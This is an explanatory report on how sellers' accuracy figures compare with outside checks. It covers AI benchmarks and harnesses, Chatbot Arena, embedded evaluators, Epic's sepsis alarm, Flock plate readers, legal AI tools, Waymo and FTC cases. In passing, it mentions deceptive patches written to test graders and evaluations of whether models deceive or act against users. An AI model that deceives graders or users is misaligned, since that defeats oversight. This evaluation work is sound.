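For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), engineers wrote 100 new tasks, and for nearly half of them they also supplied alternative, lazy or deliberately deceptive patches that the grading had to classify correctly. As a compromise, Pigott published 24 of the tasks for inspection and withheld the other 76. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.1 per cent on the revised SWE-Bench Pro but 46.5 per cent on this benchmark. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.9 per cent on Pro and 63.7 per cent here. Pigott had picked tasks that were difficult for current models and used a different harness, so both pairs of scores could be correct. But a buyer who saw only one of the benchmarks would reach a different conclusion about how good the models are, and which is better, than a buyer who saw only the other.

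## Sellers' figures compared with outsiders' figures

The audits of SWE-bench examined whether a test was sound. A more direct way to check a seller is to run the same test on the same model and compare the scores. This covers the first of the four steps from score to claim, whether the seller obtained the score as stated.

### One science test, run again

Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions from the GPQA science benchmark, on eight leading models from eight companies. It then compared its scores with the published ones.

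| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

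None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic exaggeration is rare. Mistral had not published a score, so its figure comes from an outside evaluator whose result it endorsed. The sellers published the other seven figures themselves.

A single comparison like this can detect only a large exaggeration. With a standard error of 2.7 points, the gap has to exceed about 5.3 points to be significant, and a 3-point exaggeration would be missed about four times in five. When the results are pooled, the seven sellers' figures exceed Epoch AI's by an average of 1.1 points, with a smaller standard error of about 1.0. That is compatible with no exaggeration, but also with an average exaggeration of 3 points.

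Even this margin is uncertain. Both sides used the same questions, so luck in the choice of questions should largely cancel out, which would make the excess more certain than it looks. But the calculation also ignores chance in the sellers' own runs, which would make the excess less certain. If the excess is real, sellers may have published the best of a few runs, or they may simply know which instructions suit their own models.

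Epoch AI is not a complete outsider either. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI created. The two kept the arrangement quiet until OpenAI announced its o3 model with a FrontierMath score, and OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. This is little reason to doubt the GPQA comparison, in which OpenAI's figure looks much like everyone else's.

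The comparison covers one model per company and one benchmark, where the harness has little effect because the model just reads a question and picks an answer. A harness can make far more difference when a model has to take hundreds of actions and remember what it has learned.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, rules and goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished the level. A model's score depends on how its number of actions compares with that baseline.

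In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which was strangely low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had access to its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

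OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and summarise a long history instead of cutting it off, a method OpenAI calls compaction. With both settings on, Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the public games, up from 13.3 per cent, and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that evaluators should use these settings because its customers do.

A company has a stake in whether a test is fair to its product, so its complaint is not the best evidence that the test is unfair. But ARC Prize then ran OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways on games it keeps private. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

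| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

OpenAI was right that the harness mattered. With its features on, Astra did better at no reasoning effort than at maximum effort in the standard harness. The best run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

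OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares Astra with other models using scores from different harnesses. It lists Astra at 99.9 per cent, measured on the harness with OpenAI's features, beside Sol at 7.8 per cent, measured on the standard one. OpenAI disclosed Astra's harness in a footnote, but a reader had to know the July story to realise that Sol's score came from a different one. The technology news site TNW repeated the comparison without the caveat, as it admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

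In the standard harness, the score rose about eightfold, from 7.8 per cent for Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra. Neither company has given a score for Sol on the same games with OpenAI's features. If those features had multiplied Sol's score by as much as they did on the public games, Sol would have scored about 22 per cent, and Astra's improvement would have been between four- and fivefold. The mixed comparison makes it nearly thirteenfold. Astra was a huge advance by any of these measures, so it is odd that OpenAI chose the one unsound comparison.

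The comparison with a rival was probably more misleading. OpenAI's table lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.2 per cent, an apparent deficit of 70 points. According to TNW, Nvidia built a harness that took Opus 5 from that score to clearing every level. This suggests that the harness accounted for much of the 70 points, although clearing every level is not the same as scoring 99.9, because the score also counts actions.

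ARC Prize did not accept either harness as the correct one and now publishes both scores, with labels. Its standard harness measures how models compare when given the same minimal interface and left to determine what to write down. The other measures how well a model performs with the tools its maker designed for it.

This seems the right answer, and different buyers will want different columns. A firm that plans to use OpenAI's coding product, or to call the same features from its own software, will get something closer to the second score. A firm choosing between two companies' models needs scores for both in the standard harness, or for each in its maker's best harness. Neither column shows much about how well a model would do office work, since the games have fixed rules and goals. ARC Prize itself wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

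OpenAI also selected the best result from six effort settings, as it acknowledged in a general note under its tables. The draft it sent to journalists gave 98.6 per cent, which matches the score at maximum effort, while the published 99.9 matches the score at high effort. Choosing the effort setting therefore added only 1.3 points, compared with 37 from choosing the harness.

### Numbers that moved after the launch

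TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of the same launch page and found that OpenAI had changed five figures after publishing it. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2 to 2 per cent and back to 4.2. The FrontierMath score of a rival, Claude Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8 to 78 per cent and then settled at 83. Most of the changes favoured Astra, but two of Anthropic's scores on a health benchmark went up.

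OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points from run to run. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, said that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies say what changed when they revise one. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, criticised the practice as "benchmaxxing". They noted that OpenAI had not said how many items its hallucination test contained. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether the difference between 4.2 and 2 per cent is noise.

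However, OpenAI's page also included a result that was unfavorable to its new model. On the Intelligence Index, a combined score from Artificial Analysis, Astra got 61.2, Sol 60.9 and Fable 5.1 65.7. On that row alone, Astra looked hardly better than the older Sol and worse than its rival, Fable 5.1.

### Twenty-seven private entries

The best evidence that companies select among private versions of a model comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that began at the University of California, Berkeley. As Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, explains, visitors type in a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. A model with a lead of D points should win a share of the votes equal to

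1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time.

The site let companies test unreleased models privately and publish only the one they chose. *The Leaderboard Illusion* uses random contests collected between January and March 2025 to identify the companies behind the anonymous models. It reports 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, ten from Google and none from university laboratories.

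How much this helps is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the gain at about 100 points from ten private variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these figures depended on how widely the simulated scores varied, which the researchers had picked arbitrarily. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and this gain disappeared as new votes came in.

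LMArena's 11-point figure counts only gains from luck, while the larger figures can also include real differences between variants. If a company releases its best variant, the gain from those differences is real. LMArena thinks helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

The researchers also entered two identical copies of one model. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena objected, correctly, that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. But a company with many entries can exploit that noise. If Meta's 27 variants had been equally good and had similar margins, the highest-rated would have scored about 21 points too high on average. Its rating would then imply that it should win 53 per cent of the votes against an equal opponent, a small edge that could still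 lift it past several models.

LMArena said it would mark a company's score as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. This is a good way to correct for lucky scores, but it does not reveal what the other variants scored. The paper recommended publishing every result permanently and limiting each company to perhaps three private variants at a time.

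They also disagree about fairness. LMArena said that any company could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, under a policy published in March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said that Cohere had entered private variants only for the study. LMArena also has an interest in the dispute, because it has its own reputation to defend.

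Private entries give a seller data as well as scores. When the researchers ran three variants instead of one, the share of the site's prompts that they collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. They then trained a model on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the gain on the real leaderboard could be quite different. The experiment still bears on the third step, whether a score measures the ability it is named for, because the model got better at this kind of contest without improving much in general.

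New votes could not have fixed the problem with Llama 4. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in the Arena that it had tuned for conversation, then released a different one. Branford and Kraft report that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Each score may have been accurate for the version tested, but no customer could get a model that had achieved all the scores. Epoch AI's comparison would not have exposed this. Maverick had the largest gap of the eight, but a 2.8-point gap could easily be due to chance.

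### Right once or right every time

A seller can also choose how many attempts to count. OpenAI reported that Astra solved 88.0 per cent of the tasks in SRE-Bench, a software reverse-engineering test, in one attempt and 99.2 per cent within four. Someone who wants to leave a model unsupervised might care more about how often it solves a task on all four attempts.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this kind of consistency for Google. Their benchmark has 544 prompts in groups of four closely related questions, all of them easy for people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a group, the same five averaged 85.8 per cent, ranging from 80.5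 to 92.4.

Much of this drop comes from multiplication. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its mistakes fall at random, it will get four answers in a row right about 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴). The lower figure is therefore not evidence of a separate weakness hidden by the single-try score, but it does mean that the mistakes are scattered. If a model always failed the same few questions, its two scores would be about equal, and a buyer could learn which jobs not to give it.

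The difference matters at the fourth step, which is judging whether an ability carries over to the buyer's use. A process with 20 steps in a row, each 97 per cent reliable, finishes without a mistake only 54 per cent of the time. A person who asks one question and can recognise a bad answer may find 97 per cent reliability good enough.

The exam is harder for models than a random sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and a failure would look absurd. About 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so a firm that uses a model only for text should expect fewer mistakes.

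*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4 per cent, followed by another OpenAI model and then Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The company that published the test evidently did not choose it for the result, since a rival's model won. The ranking is less secure, because with 136 groups of questions, chance leaves a margin of more than four points either side of the leader's score. Also, of the five models used to pick the questions, two were Google's, two were Anthropic's and only one was OpenAI's, so the test may contain more questions of the kind that Google's and Anthropic's models get wrong.

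### What company leaders predicted

Sellers also make claims about future products, which can be compared with what later happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Nearly everyone else had expected too little progress. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the public underestimated it most, while AI experts were somewhat closer.

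In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a bolder forecast than most. AI reached 94 per cent by September 2026. In a survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

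Benchmark scores are weak evidence on whether benchmark scores mislead. But forecasters also underestimated revenue, which, like the mathematics, doesn't depend on a seller's choice of harness. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year in sales by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

Forecasters did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI checked a set of predictions for the end of 2025 and found that the median was 40 per cent on FrontierMath, against an actual 40.7, and close on several other tests. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 points too low. Most forecasters, including Todd, were also right to expect little visible effect on national output and employment so far.

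Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months. That is a good record for predictions about a new technology, though a buyer who signs a one-year contract expecting a feature in six months could still pay for the full year without ever using it. Anyone can check a forecast when its date arrives, which gives leaders a reason to be careful that they don't have when they leave bad results out of a brochure.

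### What outside evaluators may publish

An outsider who tests a company's private model usually has to send it the questions, and the company could then keep them. Google DeepMind has piloted a way to prevent this. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes using cryptographically secure environments to build trust in benchmarks of proprietary models. In principle, a double-blind test lets the company keep its model secret and the tester keep the questions secret.

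Other checks require access from inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR, the nonprofit that had asked maintainers to review AI patches, would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*).

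The first results came out three weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to take a good deal on trust, but they know how much because the agreement allowed METR to disclose the removal and say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence.

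The assessment also produced a direct comparison between a seller's figure and an outsider's. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's statement was consistent with its own estimate but erred on the low side, and a company has less reason to boast about a number that bears on how dangerous its work might be.

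OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* let the groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Each group has a limited task. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for example, describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. The review checks those tests as well as OpenAI's models.

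OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praised the choice of groups but agreed that the terms fell short of the promise. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by early December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's four-month project, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models could act against their users. Apollo could say so because it had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work in public, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency".

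## Products in use: outside tests and legal cases

Most tests of general-purpose models stop before the fourth step from score to claim, which is to check whether an ability carries over to the buyer's use, because buyers use these models for so many things. A product sold for one job is easier to check. A hospital that buys a program to warn of an infection soon learns which patients had it, and a police officer can look at a photograph and see whether a camera misread the number plate. People who do not sell the product can therefore test it on data the seller did not choose, which is called outside validation.

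### An alarm that copied the doctors

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages the body's own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise while it is developing. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to more than half of American hospitals, released a program that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

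Epic reported that the program had an area under the curve, or AUC, of 76 to 83 per cent. The AUC is how often the program gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so a coin toss would get 50 per cent. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a 2021 study in which researchers there checked the program against nearly 40,000 hospital stays and found an AUC of 63 per cent. The program raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12 per cent of those patients had sepsis.

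Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis and was not wrong. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The program therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, and doctors miss some cases. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use, and ignored scores produced after a clinician had acted. So Epic's figure could pass the first step, whether the seller obtained the score as stated, and still fail the third, because it did not measure early warning of sepsis.

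The program missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study and pointed to 183 patients whom the program had flagged and staff might otherwise have missed. They were about 7 per cent of the patients with sepsis, and the program raised several thousand false alarms in finding them.

A second Michigan study suggested that even 63 per cent overstated the program's performance. Doctors who suspect sepsis order tests and antibiotics, and those orders go into the patient's record, where the program could use them. When the researchers used only data from before any tests or treatment, the program did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). An alarm of this kind can score quite well while adding little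 to what doctors already suspect.

Results also varied widely between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of more than 800,000 patient visits at nine hospitals, in which the program did worse where sepsis was more common. Other hospitals therefore could not simply use Michigan's figure in place of Epic's.

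### What Epic changed

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, a few months before the first Michigan study came out, and released it in 2022. The new version adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, as the trade publication Becker's reported in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. It also replaced a fairly simple formula with a model built from many small decision trees, which each hospital could retrain on its own past patients.

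*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems after each had switched to the new version. Two of the researchers, Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, had also worked on the critical 2021 study. To compare the sites fairly, the team set the alarm at each one to catch 60 per cent of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

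| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, per cent | 82 | 85 | 90 | 92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, per cent | 13 | 26 | 25 | 20 |
| Score needed to trigger an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Sepsis cases left out, per cent | 30 | 15 | 10 | 20 |

Epic had told the researchers that its own tests gave an AUC of 83 to 86 per cent, so this time the outside results supported the seller's figure. At the same four sites the old version had an AUC of 65 to 84 per cent, and only 7 to 14 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

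The last two rows of the table matter to a hospital about to switch the alarm on. A threshold copied from Emory would be far too high for Michigan. The cases left out were patients who met the definition of sepsis within their first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on the program for these patients because its scores are erratic without a blood count. If these cases count as missed, the alarm caught between 42 and 54 per cent of all sepsis cases, depending on the site, rather than 60.

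Doctors could see the alerts during this study, which complicates the result. The definition of sepsis depends partly on whether a doctor orders antibiotics and a culture, so an alert that prompts those orders can help a patient meet the definition, and the alert then counts as correct. The share of patients with sepsis did not rise after the switch, which suggests the effect was small.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by running the new version on 198,494 visits in Massachusetts without showing anyone the scores. They checked the same scores against three established definitions of sepsis. A seller could truthfully publish any of the three resulting AUCs, which were 94 per cent on the definition behind American hospital quality reports, 89 per cent on the consensus definition, and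 85 per cent on one designed for public-health surveillance.

The choice of patients made a bigger difference. About two thirds of the visits were by people whom the emergency department sent home, and hardly any of them had sepsis. Such people are easy to rank below someone who is seriously ill. When only admitted patients were counted, the AUC on the consensus definition fell from 89 to 75 per cent. It was also 75 per cent when Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for lactic acid, a blood test that doctors often request when they suspect sepsis. A doctor deciding which admitted patients to worry about should expect an AUC closer to 75 than to 89 per cent.

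Neither study measured whether the alarm saved lives. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 health care organisations were using the new version, while more than 100 still used the old one.

### Why alerts get worse when the disease is rare

Even the better version is wrong most of the times it raises an alert. This is mainly because few patients have sepsis.

A test's sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a study of Epic's new version from June 2026, found a sensitivity of 62 per cent and a specificity of 87.6 per cent. Suppose a seller demonstrates a program with these rates on 10,000 records, half of them from patients with sepsis, and a hospital then uses it on 10,000 patients, of whom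 2 per cent have sepsis.

| | Half have sepsis | 2 per cent have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 5,000 | 200 |
| Correct alerts (62 per cent of them) | 3,100 | 124 |
| Patients without sepsis | 5,000 | 9,800 |
| False alarms (12.4 per cent of them) | 620 | 1,215 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 83 per cent | 9 per cent |

The program is exactly as good at its job in both columns. In general, if a share p of patients have the disease, the share of alerts that are correct is

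(sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

In the study, 3.3 per cent of patients had sepsis and 14.5 per cent of alerts were correct, the same share the formula gives.

An accuracy figure can hide all of this. If accuracy means the share of patients the program classifies correctly, it rises from 75 per cent in the first column to 87 per cent in the second, because most patients in the second hospital are healthy and the program raises no alert for most healthy people. A program that never raised an alert would be 98 per cent accurate there. A buyer therefore needs the sensitivity, the specificity and an estimate of how common the condition is among the people the product will screen.

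An alarm may still be worth having when nine in a hundred of its alerts are correct. If checking a patient takes a nurse two minutes and a missed case can be fatal, eleven checks is a reasonable amount of work to find each real case. But this calculation doesn't account for the risk that nurses might start to ignore the alarm.

### The licence-plate readers in Roseville

Stolen cars are rarer on the road than sepsis is in a hospital. Flock Safety sells American police forces cameras that read the licence plates of passing cars and check them against a list of wanted vehicles. The Roseville Police Department, in California, reviewed 1,427 alerts about stolen cars or cars linked to felonies and found that 1,011 (71 per cent) were misreads and the other 416 were correct.

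Forrester's *Rules Of The Road*, a consultancy's article on the risks of buying AI, soon repeated that number without its denominator. It contrasts the 71 per cent with Flock's statement that its cameras read plates with 96 per cent accuracy in optimal conditions, and treats the gap as a fall in performance between the laboratory and the street. But Flock's 96 per cent is a share of the plates that pass the camera, while Roseville's 71 per cent is a share of the alerts. Almost every plate, whether read correctly or not, matches nothing on the list and causes no alert.

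Roseville has not said how many plates its cameras read. Flock Safety's *Oroville CA PD*, a page of usage figures for another Californian force, lists 134,843 vehicles in 30 days. At that rate, cameras would log about 3.2 million vehicles in two years, and 1,011 false alerts would be one for every 3,200 vehicles. Because so few of the cars scanned are wanted, most alerts could be false whether the system misread 4 per cent of plates or 1 per cent.

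Flock also claims to capture 93% of plates accurately, according to the Institute for Justice (2026), a public-interest law firm. With more than 20 billion reads a month, that would mean about 1.4 billion errors a month, nearly all harmless because they match no wanted car.

A third claim is harder to reconcile with Roseville's count. Flock says on its website that only nine of every million alerts it sends to police are flagged as inaccurate. Security Management's *Clocking Flock* reports that the magazine could not verify this. Here the denominators match, since both figures are shares of alerts. At that rate, Roseville should have had no false alerts among its 1,427, but it had 1,011.

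TechSpot reports that Flock blamed Roseville's unusual camera set-up. That may explain why Roseville did worse than other towns, but probably not a gap of this size. A more likely explanation is that Flock's figure includes only reported errors, so every unreported mistake counts as a correct alert. According to Forrester, a dispatch supervisor in Roseville said that staff had memorised one false match and no longer escalated it. The supervisor's remark also suggests that the same few cars set off many of the 1,011 false alerts.

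Some of the false alerts come from a setting that police asked for. A Flock representative quoted by Schneier (2026), in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, said the system sends an alert even when it matches only part of a plate, because a witness may remember only part. Flock tells officers to compare the full plate themselves. Reducing missed cases usually means more false alarms, and a force looking for a kidnapped child might reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid one missed case.

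The harm from a misread depends on what officers do next. Roseville requires a dispatcher to compare the photograph with the list and an officer to check the actual plate, and it reports that no misread led to a stop or an arrest. Other forces have been less careful. In February 2026, police in Sherwood, Arkansas, held a couple at gunpoint with their six-week-old baby in the car after a Flock camera misread their plate. The Institute for Justice has searched news reports and court records, which will not include every case, and found at least 27 such cases since 2018, involving plate readers of all makes. An audit in Los Angeles found that police had improperly investigated 161 people in two months after plate readers flagged their cars, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*.

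### Legal research without invented cases

Lawyers who rely on an AI tool have to check its work, but sellers have advertised tools that seem to make this unnecessary. Ordinary chatbots had embarrassed several lawyers by inventing court cases. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two main sellers of legal databases, built tools that search real documents before they answer. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

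Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University tested the tools in 2024 with 202 legal questions that they had registered in advance. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that did not support it. LexisNexis's tool hallucinated on about 17 per cent of the questions and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool on about 33 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for GPT-4 without a legal database.

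Searching a database clearly helped, but a tool can still cite a real case and misdescribe what the court decided. Read literally, LexisNexis's promise is only that the link leads to a real document, so it could be true of an answer that the researchers marked as a hallucination. A busy lawyer is unlikely to read it so literally. The claim fails at the third step because a working link is a poor measure of a correct answer.

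The 17 and 33 per cent are not error rates for everyday legal work either, because the researchers included questions with false premises to see whether the tools would object. One example was asking why a judge had dissented in a case where the judge had not. Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests had found about 90 per cent accuracy. Different questions could explain much of the disagreement. A law firm could settle it for its own purposes by trying the tools on 50 questions it has already answered.

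Newer tools have done better against a more useful standard, the performance of lawyers. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI gave 200 legal research questions to three specialised products, to ChatGPT and to a group of lawyers. The four AI products scored between 74 and 78 per cent overall, and the lawyers scored 69. Without the lawyers' score, a reader might have thought 78 per cent too low for professional use. But neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters had a product in the test, so it cannot show whether the tools in the Stanford study have improved.

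### Waymo's crash figures

A seller can also publish enough for outsiders to check its claim. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers. In a 2025 paper in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, researchers working with the company analysed 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They estimated that Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving a serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Serious crashes are rare, so the estimate had a wide range of uncertainty, from 39 to 99 per cent.

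The result depends heavily on which human drivers the company chose for the comparison. National averages would be misleading because they include lorries, country roads and motorways. The researchers instead used police crash records and traffic counts for passenger vehicles in the same counties, left out motorways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. They counted every crash that involved a Waymo car, whoever caused it.

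The researchers raised the human figure for injury crashes in general, which works in Waymo's favour. They did this because people often do not tell the police about minor injuries, whereas Waymo has to report its crashes to the federal road-safety regulator. The size of the correction, based on a government estimate of how many injury crashes go unreported, is debatable, but it has little bearing on serious injuries, which the police seldom miss.

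Waymo has an interest in the answer, as a drug company does in a trial of its own drug, but it has less choice about what to report. The regulator publishes the crash reports, so anyone can count them and read what happened. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo also compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, and found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury than for human drivers. Waymo employees helped write the study, but the claims came from people who wanted compensation, and Waymo could not decide which ones to count. Outsiders have more difficulty confirming the mileage, which comes from Waymo.

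The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A careful, sober driver would have fewer crashes than average, so taking a Waymo would reduce that person's crash risk by less than 85 per cent. For a city deciding whether to allow the cars, the average is the right comparison, because the cars would replace drunk and tired drivers too.

Waymo's claim directly concerns the fourth step. It is based on counts of injuries on public roads, the outcome that passengers and other road users care about, so nobody has to infer safety from a driving test score.

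### Evidence before the claim

Most sellers publish much less than Waymo, but American law still requires them to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim about their product at the time they make the claim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has held this since the 1970s. A seller who guesses at a figure breaks the rule even if the figure turns out to be right. If an advertisement says "tests prove" something, the seller must also have those tests.

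The rule suits accuracy figures because a regulator can ask for the evidence without first establishing the true number. The Federal Trade Commission's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) sets out a complaint against Workado, which sold a program for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98 per cent accurate. The complaint alleged that the company lacked reliable evidence for the figure. The detector's model had been tuned for academic writing, but Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing text. It was right about 53 per cent of the time on non-academic text.

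According to the Federal Trade Commission's announcement of the case, the company had told customers that it developed the detector on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC said this was false. If the detector did reach 98 per cent on academic essays, the number failed at the fourth step, because it did not carry over to the customers' writing.

The FTC describes the 53 per cent as accuracy on general-purpose content in its announcement, but as accuracy on AI-generated text in its analysis. If the detector identified 53 per cent of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged very few human-written ones, it would be much better than a coin toss, though still far from 98 per cent. The analysis also does not give the number of texts tested, so an outsider could not work out a margin of error.

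Workado settled with the FTC under an order that forbids it to make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence", which it must keep. It must post a description of the evidence on its website within a day of making such a claim. It also had to email its customers about the settlement. The FTC gave final approval on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit in *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, and the order lasts 20 years.

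The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can set aside such orders, as it did in December 2025 with its 2024 order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. It did so as part of the Trump administration's policy of removing burdens on AI companies. The Rytr case concerned what customers might do with the tool, not an accuracy figure. The FTC's case page still showed the Workado order as final in January 2026.

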